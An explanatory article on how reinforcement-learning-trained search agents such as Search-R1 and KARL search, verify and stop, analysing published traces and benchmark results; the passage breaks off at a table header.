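# How language models trained by reinforcement learning search, verify and stop, and where they fail

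## How language models are trained to search while they reason

In search-augmented reasoning, a language model answering a question can pause, send a query to a search engine and continue with the results in its context. Searching helps with facts that are missing from the model's training text and with obscure facts, on which its memory is unreliable. Since early 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to teach models to search in this way. The model attempts a question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to generate the text of the better ones. In the basic version, the model is given no examples of good searches. It learns what to ask, whether to check a finding and when to stop by trial and error, with uneven results. A trained model may look up a fact that is already in its context on one question, then answer the next from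 a single passage that offers little evidence.

In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues train agents of this kind to search the general web, financial filings and scientific literature. A single attempt during training often takes hundreds of searches, so fees for commercial search services add up quickly.

Trained search is the latest of several ways to connect a model to a search engine. In one-shot retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, software searches once using the user's question and gives the results to the model, which then writes its answer. In prompted search, written instructions explain how to call the search engine, and the model may call it repeatedly. Prompted search leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas trained search changes them. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*,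 criticize one-shot retrieval because it cannot refine a query based on the results, and prompted search because it depends on hand-written workflows that do not adapt to unfamiliar tasks. Prompted search can also perform worse than one-shot retrieval. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, tested two prompted methods, IRCoT and Search-o1, on a model with 7 billion parameters. Averaged over seven question sets, IRCoT answered 23.9% of questions correctly and Search-o1 answered 20.6%, compared with 30.4% for one-shot retrieval. With a model twice as large, Search-o1 scored slightly higher than one-shot retrieval, so the disadvantage seems to be limited to small models.

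### The search loop

Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues released in March 2025, became the standard design for trained search. A model trained this way might be asked, for example, where the composer of the opera *Hansel and Gretel* was born. This is a multi-hop question, one that requires chaining two or more facts. The composer is Engelbert Humperdinck, who was born in Siegburg, Germany.

The model first receives the question in a short template with instructions to reason whenever it gets new information, search if it lacks some knowledge, and answer once it needs nothing further. Jin and colleagues left out any encouragement to reflect or to follow a particular method because they wanted to observe what training produces on its own. Any checking that appears later is therefore not the result of an explicit instruction to check.

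The model then writes some reasoning and, if it needs a fact, a query such as "composer of Hansel and Gretel opera" between a pair of search tags. At the closing tag, the model stops writing while software runs the search and inserts the top passages into the text between their own tags. The model then resumes with the question, its earlier reasoning and all earlier results still in its context. It can write a second query, this time about the composer, Humperdinck, or put an answer between answer tags, which ends the attempt. If its output contains neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts the line "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the model tries again.

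Each pass through this loop uses one unit of a search budget, the maximum number of searches or steps a model is allowed. Search-R1's budget is four actions. In the published algorithm, answers and malformed outputs also count as actions, so the model can search at most three times before answering. The prompt template doesn't mention this limit and states that the model can search as many times as it wants.

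A trace is the full record of one attempt, including the reasoning, queries, results and answer. A rollout is a trace the model produces during training so that a program can score it.

### What the training rewards

Search-R1 uses an answer-only reward, which scores a rollout only by its final answer. A program extracts the answer and gives the rollout 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference text and 0 otherwise, so "Siegburg" scores 1 and "a town near Bonn called Siegburg" scores 0. A rollout that finds Siegburg in one search scores the same as one that finds it in three. A process reward would also score individual steps, such as whether a search was necessary. Jin and colleagues used neither a process reward nor a learned reward model, partly to save computation and partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is sensitive to the exact form of the reward.

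The training objective is to raise the average score without letting the model drift too far from where it started:

$$J(\theta)\;=\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Training adjusts the weights θ to maximize *J*. Here *x* is a question from the training set, *y* is the trace that the model π<sub>θ</sub> produces while using the search engine, *r* is the exact-match score, and 𝔼 is the average over questions and traces. The second term measures how far the model's behavior has moved from that of a fixed reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Jin and colleagues use a light penalty, with β set to 0.001. Apart from the search engine, this is the usual objective for training language models by reinforcement learning.

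Two algorithms are common for this training. One of them, PPO (proximal policy optimization), trains a second network, the value model, to predict a rollout's final score from any point in it. The advantage is how much the actual score exceeds this prediction, and it determines how strongly training reinforces the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) at that point. If the value model predicted 0.3 after the second query and the answer turned out right, scoring 1, the advantage at that point is 0.7, and the tokens there become more likely. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than 20% from its old value in one update. Jin and colleagues also set the discount factor to 1, so a correct answer counts as much after a long search as after a short one.

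GRPO (group relative policy optimization) drops the value model, which saves memory, and compares rollouts for the same question with one another. Search-R1 samples five per question. Lin and colleagues define a rollout's advantage as its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one rollout in five is right, it gets an advantage of 2 and the other four get −0.5 each. When all five are right, or all wrong, the comparison gives no signal. A rollout's single advantage applies to everything the model wrote in it, so a decisive query and a pointless one in the same successful rollout are reinforced equally.

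### Why the loss leaves out retrieved text

A rollout contains the model's reasoning and search queries, along with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. PPO and GRPO both work token by token over the whole sequence, so without a correction they would treat the passages as the model's own output. Training would then change the model's probability of generating those passages itself, which has nothing to do with searching well. The probability would rise after a correct answer and fall after a wrong one, even if every sentence in the passages was true.

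Search-R1 therefore masks the retrieved tokens. It marks each token 1 if the model generated it and 0 if the search engine supplied it, and only tokens marked 1 count toward the loss, the quantity that training reduces by adjusting the weights. The model still conditions its next words on the retrieved passages.

Jin and colleagues used PPO to train the same 7B model with and without the mask. Average exact match over seven question sets was 0.431 with masking and 0.343 without, and the masked model scored higher on all seven. At 3B the averages were 0.303 and 0.262, but the unmasked model scored slightly higher on two multi-hop sets where both models did poorly. The benefit is therefore clearer for the larger model.

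### The shared test conditions and the first result

Much of the later research reuses Search-R1's set-up, sometimes including the training questions. The models are the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open-weight family from Alibaba. Each comes in a base version, trained only to continue text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions. The search engine uses E5, a retriever that matches passages to queries by meaning, and returns three passages per query from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia.

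Questions in three of the seven sets, TriviaQA, PopQA and Natural Questions (queries people typed into Google), mostly need a single fact. The other four sets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle, are multi-hop. Jin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA for 500 steps and used the remaining five sets to see whether the skill transfers. The table gives exact match for the 7B models. "Trained without search" is a base model trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions without a search engine.

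| Question set | Memory only, untrained | One-shot retrieval | Trained without search | Search-R1 (base, PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.134 | 0.349 | 0.297 | 0.480 |
| TriviaQA | 0.408 | 0.585 | 0.539 | 0.638 |
| PopQA | 0.140 | 0.392 | 0.202 | 0.457 |
| HotpotQA | 0.183 | 0.299 | 0.242 | 0.433 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.273 | 0.382 |
| MuSiQue | 0.031 | 0.058 | 0.083 | 0.196 |
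| Bamboogle | 0.120 | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.432 |
| Average | 0.181 | 0.304 | 0.276 | 0.431 |

Search-R1 averages 0.431 across all the datasets, against 0.304 for one-shot retrieval. Most of the gain comes from the multi-hop sets, where the average rises from 0.200 to 0.361; on the other three it rises from 0.442 to 0.525. This is consistent with Search-R1's ability to search more than once. A single query about *Hansel and Gretel* may well return nothing on Humperdinck's birthplace, because the question does not name him.

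Searching accounts for only part of the gap. The one-shot baseline is an untrained model, and reinforcement learning without a search engine raised the average from 0.181 to 0.276, probably partly by teaching the model to give the short answers that exact match accepts. The 0.431 average is the best of four 7B runs. The other three, which used GRPO or started from the instruct model, averaged between 0.350 and 0.396, which is still higher than one-shot retrieval.

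The average scores for this result are safer to cite than the percentage improvements, because the percentages for the 7B model are inconsistent. In the current text of the paper, Jin and colleagues report an improvement of 24% in the abstract and 41% in the introduction and results section. The table supports the larger figure, since 0.431 is about 42% above 0.304. For the 3B model, the reported improvement is 20% in both places, which matches the averages of 0.325 and 0.270.

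### BrowseComp-Plus, a longer test

A model has little opportunity to stop too early or go on too long when a question takes only two or three searches to answer. For longer searches, many researchers use BrowseComp-Plus, which Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) derived from OpenAI's BrowseComp. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that are very hard to find but easy to check. However, it runs on the live web, where results change from week to week and the search engine may be what causes a failure.

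Chen and colleagues replaced the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question together with its answer and had it look for web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking that the pages led to the answer, and 830 questions remained. To make the evidence hard to find, the team split each question into about seven simpler queries, searched Google for each, and added the resulting pages as distractors. Each question has, on average, 6.1 documents with evidence, of which 2.9 contain the answer.

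With these labels, researchers can use the benchmark to study behavior as well as rank models, because they can check whether a model already had the evidence in its context when it stopped. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) uses only BrowseComp-Plus for this reason, and describes it as the only public benchmark of its type with document labels for each question.

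A 32B version of Search-R1 did badly on this benchmark. It answered 3.86% of questions correctly with BM25, a retriever that matches keywords, and 10.36% with a stronger neural retriever, using fewer than two searches per question in both cases. GPT-5 reached 55.9% and 70.1% with more than 20 searches. Open models of Search-R1's size have more trouble finding the evidence than reading it. Qwen3-32B, a general model, scored 83.25% when Chen and colleagues gave it all the evidence documents, but it also scored only 10.36% when it had to search with the stronger retriever. It averaged less than one search per question, although it was instructed to use the search tool.

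GPT-5 and Search-R1 differ in far more than how often they search, so comparing them cannot show how much the extra searches helped. A closer comparison uses one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, at different settings of reasoning effort. With the stronger retriever, going from low to high effort raised its searches from about 2 to 24 and its accuracy from 13.4% to 34.6%. The model also reasons at greater length at high effort, so the effect of more searching is hard to separate from the effect of longer reasoning.

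The strongest systems have since come close to a perfect score. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5.4 scored 94.94% with about 17 searches per question, helped by software that returns short, relevant snippets. An open 30B model trained for this kind of research scored 80.12% with the same software. Harder versions of the test use much larger collections. On 232 questions over 6 million Wikipedia articles, GPT-5.4 scored 51.29% with about 42 searches per question. Small models still score very low. In *CAFE* (2026), supervised training and reinforcement learning raised a Qwen2.5-7B model from 4.4% to 7.7% on BrowseComp-Plus, under the stricter exact-match scoring. Controlled training experiments often use models of that size, so their findings about stopping may not apply to an agent that routinely makes dozens of searches.

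### Kinds of search

The number of searches a model makes does not show which ones were useful. The *Hansel and Gretel* question can illustrate the difference, because a British pop singer born in Madras, India, took the name of the opera's composer, Engelbert Humperdinck, as his stage name. A search for that name can therefore return results about the wrong person.

A search is unnecessary if the model could have answered from memory. For example, a model that can reliably name the composer of *Hansel and Gretel* unaided doesn't need to look it up. To identify such searches, a researcher has to know what the model answers without the search engine.

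A search is redundant if the results the model has already retrieved are enough to answer the question. For example, if a passage states that Humperdinck, the composer of the opera, came from Siegburg, a later search for "Humperdinck composer birthplace" is redundant. To identify redundant searches, a researcher has to judge whether the passages contain enough information, regardless of what the model remembers. Over-search includes both unnecessary and redundant searches.

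Under-search is the opposite failure, in which the model relies on memory or too little evidence when it should have searched further. For example, it might look up "Engelbert Humperdinck birthplace", read one passage about the singer and answer "Madras" without checking whether the question meant the German composer of the same name.

A verification search is one whose result could show that the answer the model is about to give is wrong. For example, a model about to answer "Madras" might search for "Engelbert Humperdinck opera composer" and find that two men have that name.

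These labels can overlap. If the first passage about Siegburg came from a careless source, a second search might count as redundant, since the passage was correct and sufficient, and also as verification, since a better source could have contradicted it. The wording of a query rarely shows which label applies. Jin and colleagues describe an extra search in one of their published traces as self-verification, although the model already had enough information to answer.

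## What single traces show about checking and repetition

A trace shows what a model had already found when it searched again. Jin and colleagues published twelve traces from 7B versions of Search-R1 and marked four of them as failures. In the trace they discuss most closely, the model had to name the city and state where the pop singer who endorsed the perfume Curious was born.

### The third search in the "Curious" trace

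The model first searched for "Curious fragrance information" and got a passage naming the singer as Britney Spears. It then searched for "Britney Spears birthplace" and got McComb, Mississippi, which is the reference answer. Next it wrote "I need to find out which city and state that is" and searched for "McComb, Mississippi location", which returned a passage describing McComb as a city in Pike County, Mississippi. Just before answering, the model wrote that it only had to confirm the state, "which I already know from the previous search".

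Searching helped on this question. A comparison model trained without a search engine assumed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered "Houston". But Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two searches gave enough information, and they interpret the third as self-verification that made the model more confident.

If that reading is right, the third search should have been able to expose a mistake. The answer depended on Spears being the singer behind the perfume and on McComb being her birthplace, and a page about McComb's location tests neither. At most, it could have shown that McComb is not a city or is not in Mississippi. Even that was unlikely, because the query assumed the state and the previous passage had already named it, so the third search was redundant. A search for a second biography of Spears would have checked her birthplace, since another source might have given a different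 town.

The model's wording also fits a simpler explanation. The question contains the phrase "what city and state", and the model seems to have treated that phrase as a step it still had to complete, although "McComb, Mississippi" already supplied both. If so, the model was not resolving a doubt. The reward, which depended only on the answer, would not have discouraged the extra step.

### Other checks and guesses by Search-R1

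In a second trace, the model had to find a profession that the wrestler Chris Jericho and the singer Gary Barlow share. After one search it described Jericho as "a professional wrestler, musician, author, and actor". After another it listed Barlow's professions, which also included "musician". It could have answered then, but it searched for the two men's common profession, received another passage about Barlow, and then searched for "Chris Jericho profession". It compared the lists and answered "musician" only after this fourth search.

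Jin and colleagues call this self-verification too, and the label is better justified here. The fourth search could have mattered, because a profile of Jericho that left out music would have undermined the answer. Whether it was needed depends on where the model first got its list of his professions. The search engine returned three passages per query, but the published traces show only one of them, in shortened form. The passage shown for the first search covers Jericho's albums and television appearances without listing his professions. The fourth search looked up a fact the model had already retrieved if one of the missing passages contained the list, but it provided the first written evidence if the list came from the model's memory.

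In the Steve Cochran trace, the model repeated a search. It had to name the director of a film starring Cochran and the actor who played Sheriff Roy Coffee in the television western *Bonanza*. Its first search identified that actor as Ray Teal. It then searched for "film that starred Steve Cochran and Ray Teal" and received a biography of Cochran that mentions several of his films. It sent exactly the same query again and received the same passage. A different result was unlikely because neither the search engine nor its copy of Wikipedia had changed. Searching for the cast of each film in the biography would have been more useful.

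In its fourth search, the model included a guess in the query, looking for a "film directed by Sam Peckinpah" with the two actors. The published part of the result is about Peckinpah and mentions neither actor. The model still answered "Sam Peckinpah", but the reference answer is Louis King.

The search budget may have contributed to that guess. Three of the twelve traces, including this one, contain four searches followed by an answer. The published algorithm allows only three searches before an answer, so the software apparently allowed one final answer after the budget ran out. A rollout with no answer scores 0, so training under this budget could teach a model to guess after its fourth search. The budget may also explain why the model stopped searching in a trace about superheroes who say "SHAZAM". The model had already made four searches, the last two with an identical query, though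 Jin and colleagues present the trace as a case where it learned to stop because its source was insufficient.

The limit cannot explain every guess. For one question, the model had to name the award for which a book was a finalist, given that the book grew out of the magazine article "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?". It searched for the award three times in nearly the same words, but never searched for the book's title or for other work by the article's author. It then answered "National Magazine Award", which appears in none of the published passages. The correct answer was the Pulitzer Prize.

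In another trace the model needed to find the winner of season 2 of the television contest *The Rap Game*. The top passage described Chandra Davis, who had won a different show, *Flavor of Love*. The model named her as the winner and stopped after two searches. The passage it had just read named the other show, so the model could have caught the error without another search.

Some repeated searches were reasonable. When asked where two Spanish national parks, Teide and Garajonay, are located, the model first searched for both. The published passage covered only Garajonay, so the model searched for Teide separately. In a trace comparing the ages of two baseball executives, Jed Hoyer and John Henry, the model searched for Hoyer again because it lacked his birth year. This search returned the same published passage, which gives no birth date. The model still stated an exact date, from memory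 or from a passage left out of the published trace, and answered correctly.

The labels "successful" and "failed" are poor guides to the quality of a search, as the Weezer trace shows most clearly. The question is about the title of the rock band's debut album, and the reference answer is "The Blue Album". With one search, the model found a passage describing the album as self-titled and often known by that nickname. It repeated both facts in its reasoning and answered "Weezer". Jin and colleagues list this as a failure to break down a complex question and suggest that irrelevant passages misled the model. But the passage was relevant, and the album's actual title is *Weezer*. The problem is probably exact-match scoring, since this rollout would score 0 during training, while the same search followed by the answer "The Blue Album" would score 1.

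The opposite happened with a question about a man whose death, dramatized in a stage play, helped end capital punishment in Australia. The model answered "Ronald Ryan" after one search, and Jin and colleagues count this as a success. The published passage supports Ryan's role in ending the death penalty but does not mention a play.

### KARL and its training

Search-R1's traces are short, so they leave little room for long runs of checking. Longer traces come from KARL, a search agent that the software company Databricks described in *KARL* (March 2026). KARL is a further-trained version of the open model GLM 4.5 Air, and its only outside tool is a search engine that matches documents by meaning. On BrowseComp-Plus, training attempts can run to 200 steps, and each search returns 20 documents. When the accumulated text passes 150,000 characters, the model compresses it into a short summary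 and continues from there.

Databricks trained the model on two kinds of question. Questions in the style of BrowseComp-Plus have one short answer, and each response scores 1 or 0. Biomedical questions need a longer report, scored by the share of expected facts it covers. The reward therefore depends only on the final output. The model being trained writes the questions after exploring the documents, then attempts each one eight times. Databricks discards questions on which all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail.

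Search-R1 updates its weights continually from fresh rollouts, whereas KARL generates a large batch first and then trains on it. For a single rollout, the loss in *KARL* is

$$\text{loss}_i=\Big(\big(r_i-\hat V\big)-\beta\,\big[\ln\pi(y_i|x)-\ln\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i|x)\big]\Big)^2$$

Here *x* is a question, *y*<sub>i</sub> is one of its eight rollouts and *r*<sub>i</sub> is that rollout's reward. The baseline V̂ is estimated from the rewards of the whole group. The two logarithms compare how likely the rollout is under the new model, π, and under the model that generated the batch, π<sub>ref</sub>. Training reduces the loss by making rollouts with rewards above the baseline more likely and those with rewards below it less likely. KARL went through this cycle twice. When a long rollout includes compressions, Databricks splits it at those points and gives every segment the reward of the whole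 rollout. As with GRPO, training therefore reinforces pointless and decisive searches alike.

### Checking and stopping in KARL's traces

One of KARL's BrowseComp-Plus questions asks for the name of a maid in the third paragraph of a 2014 review. The clues describe a novelist's family and reputation, and a novel in which a character is held captive by someone three times their age. KARL identified the novelist as Benito Pérez Galdós and the novel as *Tristana*. Its seventh query already contained the correct name, "Saturna", but it ran twelve more searches before answering.

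Claude Opus 4.5, another language model, labeled all twelve searches as verification. The label fits some of them. The question asks for the name as it appears in one particular paragraph, so a search for that paragraph could have turned up a different name or spelling. Five of the searches were about Galdós's parents and siblings, which KARL had also searched for before it found the name. A source showing that he had too few siblings would have ruled him out, but that doesn't by itself justify five similarly worded searches. The earlier searches may not have found the number of siblings, but *KARL* lists only the queries and their inferred intentions, not the results. The labels are also inconsistent, since Opus described two earlier queries as "verifying" and "checking" clues, but the table lists both under exploration.

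*KARL* describes this behavior as cautious reasoning that training reduces but does not remove. A trace from the base model, GLM 4.5 Air, suggests that the habit came from that model. Asked about a graphic novel, it named the correct publisher, Sasquatch Books, by its fourth query. It confirmed four of the question's five clues but could not confirm that the author, Lynda Barry, was also known by the name of a *Star Wars* character. For the rest of its 161 searches, it alternated between that clue and the publisher it had already confirmed. Its 13th, 52nd and 161st queries were identical, and it reached the 200-step limit without answering.

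KARL answered the same question correctly in two attempts, one taking 57 steps and the other 7. In the longer attempt, it searched repeatedly for the *Star Wars* name, then accepted the publisher "given the perfect match on all other highly specific constraints". This was sensible, because the benchmark's fixed collection may not contain Barry's other name, so failing to find it is weak evidence against her. In the shorter attempt, KARL searched for the name only once before accepting the answer based on the other clues.

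KARL can also stop too early. A cricket question listed nine facts about a match, including that all but one of the winning team's batsmen scored 75 to 80 runs between them. KARL retrieved the correct scorecard. To see that it fit, the model had to add 33, 11, 31, 2 and 0, which makes 77. Instead it kept searching for a page that stated such totals. After 13 searches it declined to answer and suggested that the question might be hypothetical. KARL had the evidence it needed and failed to do the arithmetic, although its refusal looks like abstention for lack of evidence.

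A model can also repeat a search to recover documents it wants to cite. After finding the answer to a question about the children's author Fran Manushkin, KARL compressed about 113,000 characters of results into a summary of about 1,100. The summary contained the answer, the book title *Baby*, but KARL searched again for Manushkin's biography, writing that it wanted to ensure accuracy and provide citations. It had already looked up those facts, but the documents it would cite were no longer in its context. It then searched for Chicago's Willis Tower, which it had also found in its first search, and this query seems to have been little more than repetition.

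In a second question involving compression, KARL had to work out the year a cricketer entered the sport's Hall of Fame, using clues about several inductees. It answered 2009, but the correct year was 2010. One of its searches, which included "2009" and the name of the Indian player Kapil Dev, returned a document dated March 8, 2010 that reported Dev's induction, but KARL did not react to the date. *KARL* attributes the error to a summary that kept "Kapil Dev (inducted 2009)" and dropped the unfinished reasoning. The summary may have made the mistake harder to correct, but KARL had written that Dev entered in 2009 before the first compression.

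### Comparisons with the base model and Claude Sonnet 4.5

*KARL* also compares KARL with GLM 4.5 Air and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two questions, the first of which was to identify a soccer match and name the away team's third substitute. Sonnet 4.5 gave up after 25 steps, and GLM 4.5 Air used all 200 without finding the right match. KARL answered correctly after 155 steps. Databricks says KARL systematically checked every condition, but KARL's published explanation does not support this. It mentions an assistant manager's career, treats a club founded in the late 19th century as "close to the 1870s requirement", and leaves out two clues, about the other club's manager and the teams' combined number of wins. The trace is good evidence that KARL was persistent, but weaker evidence that it checked its answer carefully.

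The second question was about the genre of an author's first book, and all three models found most of the evidence. Sonnet 4.5 identified Wallah bin Wallah and his book but assumed it was a novel. Looking up the book's subject would have corrected this. GLM 4.5 Air found two possible authors and the right genre for each one's first book, then chose the wrong author. It needed to check both authors against the remaining clues, and more searches about genre would not have helped. KARL correctly answered "Poetry" after seven steps.

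### A check that changed the search

In the clearest published example of a useful check, the model reviewed what it had already found before searching further. *Sage-A1.5* (October 2026), a report from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a 35-billion-parameter agent working on a BrowseComp question. The agent had to identify an actor from clues about his role as a police commissioner, his two marriages and his second wife's family, then give his first wife's first name.

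For its first 20 turns, the agent searched broadly and made little progress. It then compared its evidence with the clues, concluded that only some of them were supported, and began searching specifically for film credits and marriages. At turn 30 it answered "Madhumati", which the evaluators accepted as a spelling of the reference answer. A baseline model kept searching broadly and settled on Tom Selleck, using a television role to satisfy a clue about a film. It gave a wrong name after 48 turns.

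The agent learned this kind of checking from training examples rather than through trial and error with a reward based only on the final answer. To create the examples, the Shanghai team had one model search while a supervisor model watched. When the searches became repetitive, progress stalled or an important conclusion needed confirmation, the supervisor added a review based only on the evidence found so far. The team then removed the supervisor's instructions and placed its reviews in the searching model's reasoning, so that the trained model would learn to review its own work. A line in the system prompt turns the behavior on.

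That switch allows a better comparison than the two traces, because researchers can run the same model with and without the reviews. *Sage-A1.5* reports this test on a specialist model used to train the final agent. Turning the reviews on raised the specialist's BrowseComp accuracy from 81.0% to 85.5%. Where both modes gave an answer, the average number of turns fell slightly, from 84.8 to 82.1.

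A model can also go through every clue without discovering that its answer is wrong. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* describes how GLM 5.1 answered a question whose clues pointed to Idaho and its state bird, the Mountain Bluebird. One clue mentioned a border with a region of a neighboring country. GLM 5.1 took this to mean that the answer lay outside the United States, chose Uttarakhand in India, and interpreted every remaining clue to fit. It answered "Himalayan Monal" after 38 searches. Kimi K2.6, another large open model, tested the clues against one US state after another and found the right bird in 37 searches.

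### Telling verification from repetition

The number of searches was nearly the same for the two bird answers, and Search-R1's "verification" of McComb looked like a check without testing anything. A more useful way to classify a search is to take the trace up to the point where the model sends the query and work through four questions:

1. What answer would the model give if it had to stop now? If it has none, it is still exploring and has nothing to verify.
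2. What result would make that answer wrong?
3. Could this query return such a result, given what the model has already seen?
4. Would the model change its answer if it did?

A search counts as verification only if a contrary result could exist and the query has a real chance of finding it. The check works only if the model would also act on what it finds. The table applies the test to five searches.

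| Search | Result that would count against the answer | Could the query return it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1: location of McComb, Mississippi | McComb is in another state | Hardly, as the query assumes the state | The passage repeated known facts |
| Search-R1: Chris Jericho's profession | A profile that omits music | Yes | The profile listed "musician" |
| Search-R1: film by Sam Peckinpah with both actors | Nothing connecting him with both actors | Yes | The published passage named neither actor, but the model kept Peckinpah |
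| KARL: third paragraph of the *Tristana* review | A different name for the maid | Yes | KARL kept "Saturna", which was correct |
| KARL: Kapil Dev and the 2009 inductees | Induction in another year | Yes | A result pointed to 2010, but KARL kept 2009 |

The second question matters because people often look for evidence that fits what they already believe. The psychologist Peter Wason showed this with a task in which participants are told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a hidden rule. They try to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspects "numbers rising by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sets fit that rule, but they also fit the broader rule "any rising numbers". Trying 1, 2, 3 would distinguish the two. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies the same tendency in language models by having them propose hypotheses and choose which evidence to test.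 Searching for the location of "McComb, Mississippi" is like trying 8, 10, 12, because almost any plausible result agrees with the answer.

The answer to the third question depends on what remains to be found. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) includes a control condition in which a second search has nothing left to find, but in the full document collections there was more. A single search missed part of the evidence for 19 claims based on Wikipedia, even though the collection contained all of it. Follow-up searches completed the evidence for at most three claims in each dataset. A model may therefore fail to write a query that finds new evidence even when there is more to find.

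If every search result in a trace agrees with the model, it is hard to judge whether the model would act on a contrary one. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with ten models and small collections of invented documents. In one experiment, the user began by suggesting a wrong answer. This reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 percentage points, and the model's searches returned counter-evidence 41 points less often. GLM-5's accuracy fell by 21 points even though its searches returned counter-evidence just as often, so its errors arose later, when it chose which documents to open or used what it read.

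In a separate experiment, Xiao and Yu placed a document supporting the wrong answer at the top of the results. MiniMax M2.5 opened the document supporting the right answer in 181 trials and still adopted the wrong answer in 66% of them. Claude Opus 5 opened that document in only 58 trials but never adopted the wrong answer in any of them. Telling models to seek counter-evidence did not reliably help, since opening more of it sometimes coincided with lower accuracy. The rates may be different on the web because the collections held only 19 to 29 very short documents, but the experiments show why a search that finds contrary evidence may still be useless as a check.

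The test does not classify every search clearly. When Search-R1 repeated its query about Cochran and Teal, it had no answer to verify yet, but the query was still repetition because it could return nothing new. GLM 4.5 Air's searches for Barry's *Star Wars* name are harder to classify. The clue was unresolved, so trying a new wording made sense, but sending the same query three times did not. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* similarly says that when agents search for a long time without finding the evidence, continuing is rational, but they need better queries.

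### Limits of published traces

Researchers choose which traces to publish, usually to illustrate a point, so published traces don't show how common a behavior is. A third of Search-R1's published traces are failures, but the best 7B model got more than half of the test questions wrong by exact match, averaged over the question sets. *KARL* compares its model with the other two under headings about KARL outperforming them. Traces from questions where Sonnet 4.5 did better might suggest different strengths and weaknesses. The source of the bird example gives totals, which make the example easier to put in context. Of the 830 questions, GLM 5.1 alone was correct on 109 and Kimi K2.6 alone on 68.

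Chance also affects a single trace. With the same weights, KARL took 57 steps on one attempt at the graphic novel question and 7 on another. If Databricks had published only the longer attempt, KARL would look much more persistent than it does in the shorter one. Estimating how often a model over-searches requires many questions and several attempts at each.

The model's written reasons also don't establish why it searched or stopped. While looking for the cricket match, KARL wrote that it had "limited steps remaining (195)", and it gave up five searches later. The limit was 200, so a shortage of steps is a poor explanation for giving up. Researchers have measured how faithfully traces reflect the causes of behavior in larger samples, but the most direct test for a single trace is to change something and run the model again. In the "Curious" trace, for example, a researcher could replace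 the final passage with one that gives a different birthplace. If the model still answered "McComb, Mississippi", the search would have done nothing to verify the answer.

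## What thousands of traces and real search logs show

Researchers measure how common a search habit is by labeling thousands of traces. Reading them all by hand takes too long, so a language model usually assigns the labels and people check a sample.

### Six types of trace

*KARL* sorts whole traces into six classes. Databricks ran the KARL model, its base model GLM 4.5 Air, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice each on 230 BrowseComp-Plus questions, for a total of 1,380 traces. For each trace, a language model recorded features such as when an answer first appeared and how many searches followed. A program then applied rules in a fixed order, and the first match usually decided the class.

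| Class | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| Running out of context | The trace reaches the context limit, or fills over 85% of it with searches continuing to the end |
| Exhaustive search, no convergence | At least 10 searches, with no answer or only an uncertain one |
| Giving up early | Fewer than 8 searches, under 40% of the context used, and no searching at the end |
| Confidently wrong early | A wrong answer appears in the first half of the trace and never changes |
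| Explore then verify | An answer appears in the first 70% of the steps, and at least two verification searches follow |
| Explore then commit | A final answer, with at least two different queries in the first third of the trace |

"Explore then commit" was the most common pattern for both KARL and Sonnet 4.5. GLM 4.5 Air much more often searched exhaustively without settling on an answer, or ran out of context. KARL also gave up early more often, and Databricks suspects that training taught it a false link between short traces and correct answers. Such a link could arise even among attempts at the same question, because an attempt that finds the answer can stop while a failing one keeps searching.

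The class names describe the traces only loosely. A trace with a single verification search falls under "explore then commit", because the rule for verifying requires two. The cricket trace, in which KARL declined to answer although it had the right scorecard, contained 13 searches, so it would count as exhaustive search under the rules. Databricks set the thresholds using 30 hand-labeled traces and found that the rules matched human labels about 75% of the time. Because of this error rate, the large difference between GLM 4.5 Air and the other two models is more reliable than a small shift in one class.

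*KARL* also reports a separate count based on BrowseComp-Plus's document labels, which requires no judgment about a search's purpose. On 87 questions, GLM 4.5 Air and KARL, the latter tested after one and two cycles of training, found every required document in both attempts. They made most of their searches after that point. When an attempt ended in a wrong answer, GLM 4.5 Air made an average of 134 searches after finding every required document. Training cut this average to 96 after one cycle and 57 after two, while accuracy on these questions rose from 53% to 71%.

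Some of those later searches may have recovered documents that KARL had lost when compressing its context, which it did a median of six times per question. The 87 questions are also a favorable sample, since every model could find the evidence for them.

### Answering too early and searching too long

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, a benchmark that checks whether agents answer when their evidence is good enough. Three experts labeled 190 traces to develop the labeling scheme. GPT-4.1-mini then labeled 28,493 traces from Qwen2.5-7B with no further training, the same model with worked examples in its prompt, and four agents trained by reinforcement learning, including Search-R1. The questions came from the seven datasets that Jin and colleagues used.

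GPT-4.1-mini gave each search result one point if it seemed to contain the answer to the query and another if it was clear, meaning that it did not mix up several possible subjects. A result with both points counts as good evidence. The table shows how often each agent answered without ever getting good evidence, and how often it got good evidence but never answered.

| Agent | Answered without good evidence | Had good evidence, never answered | Calibration error |
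|---|---|---|---|
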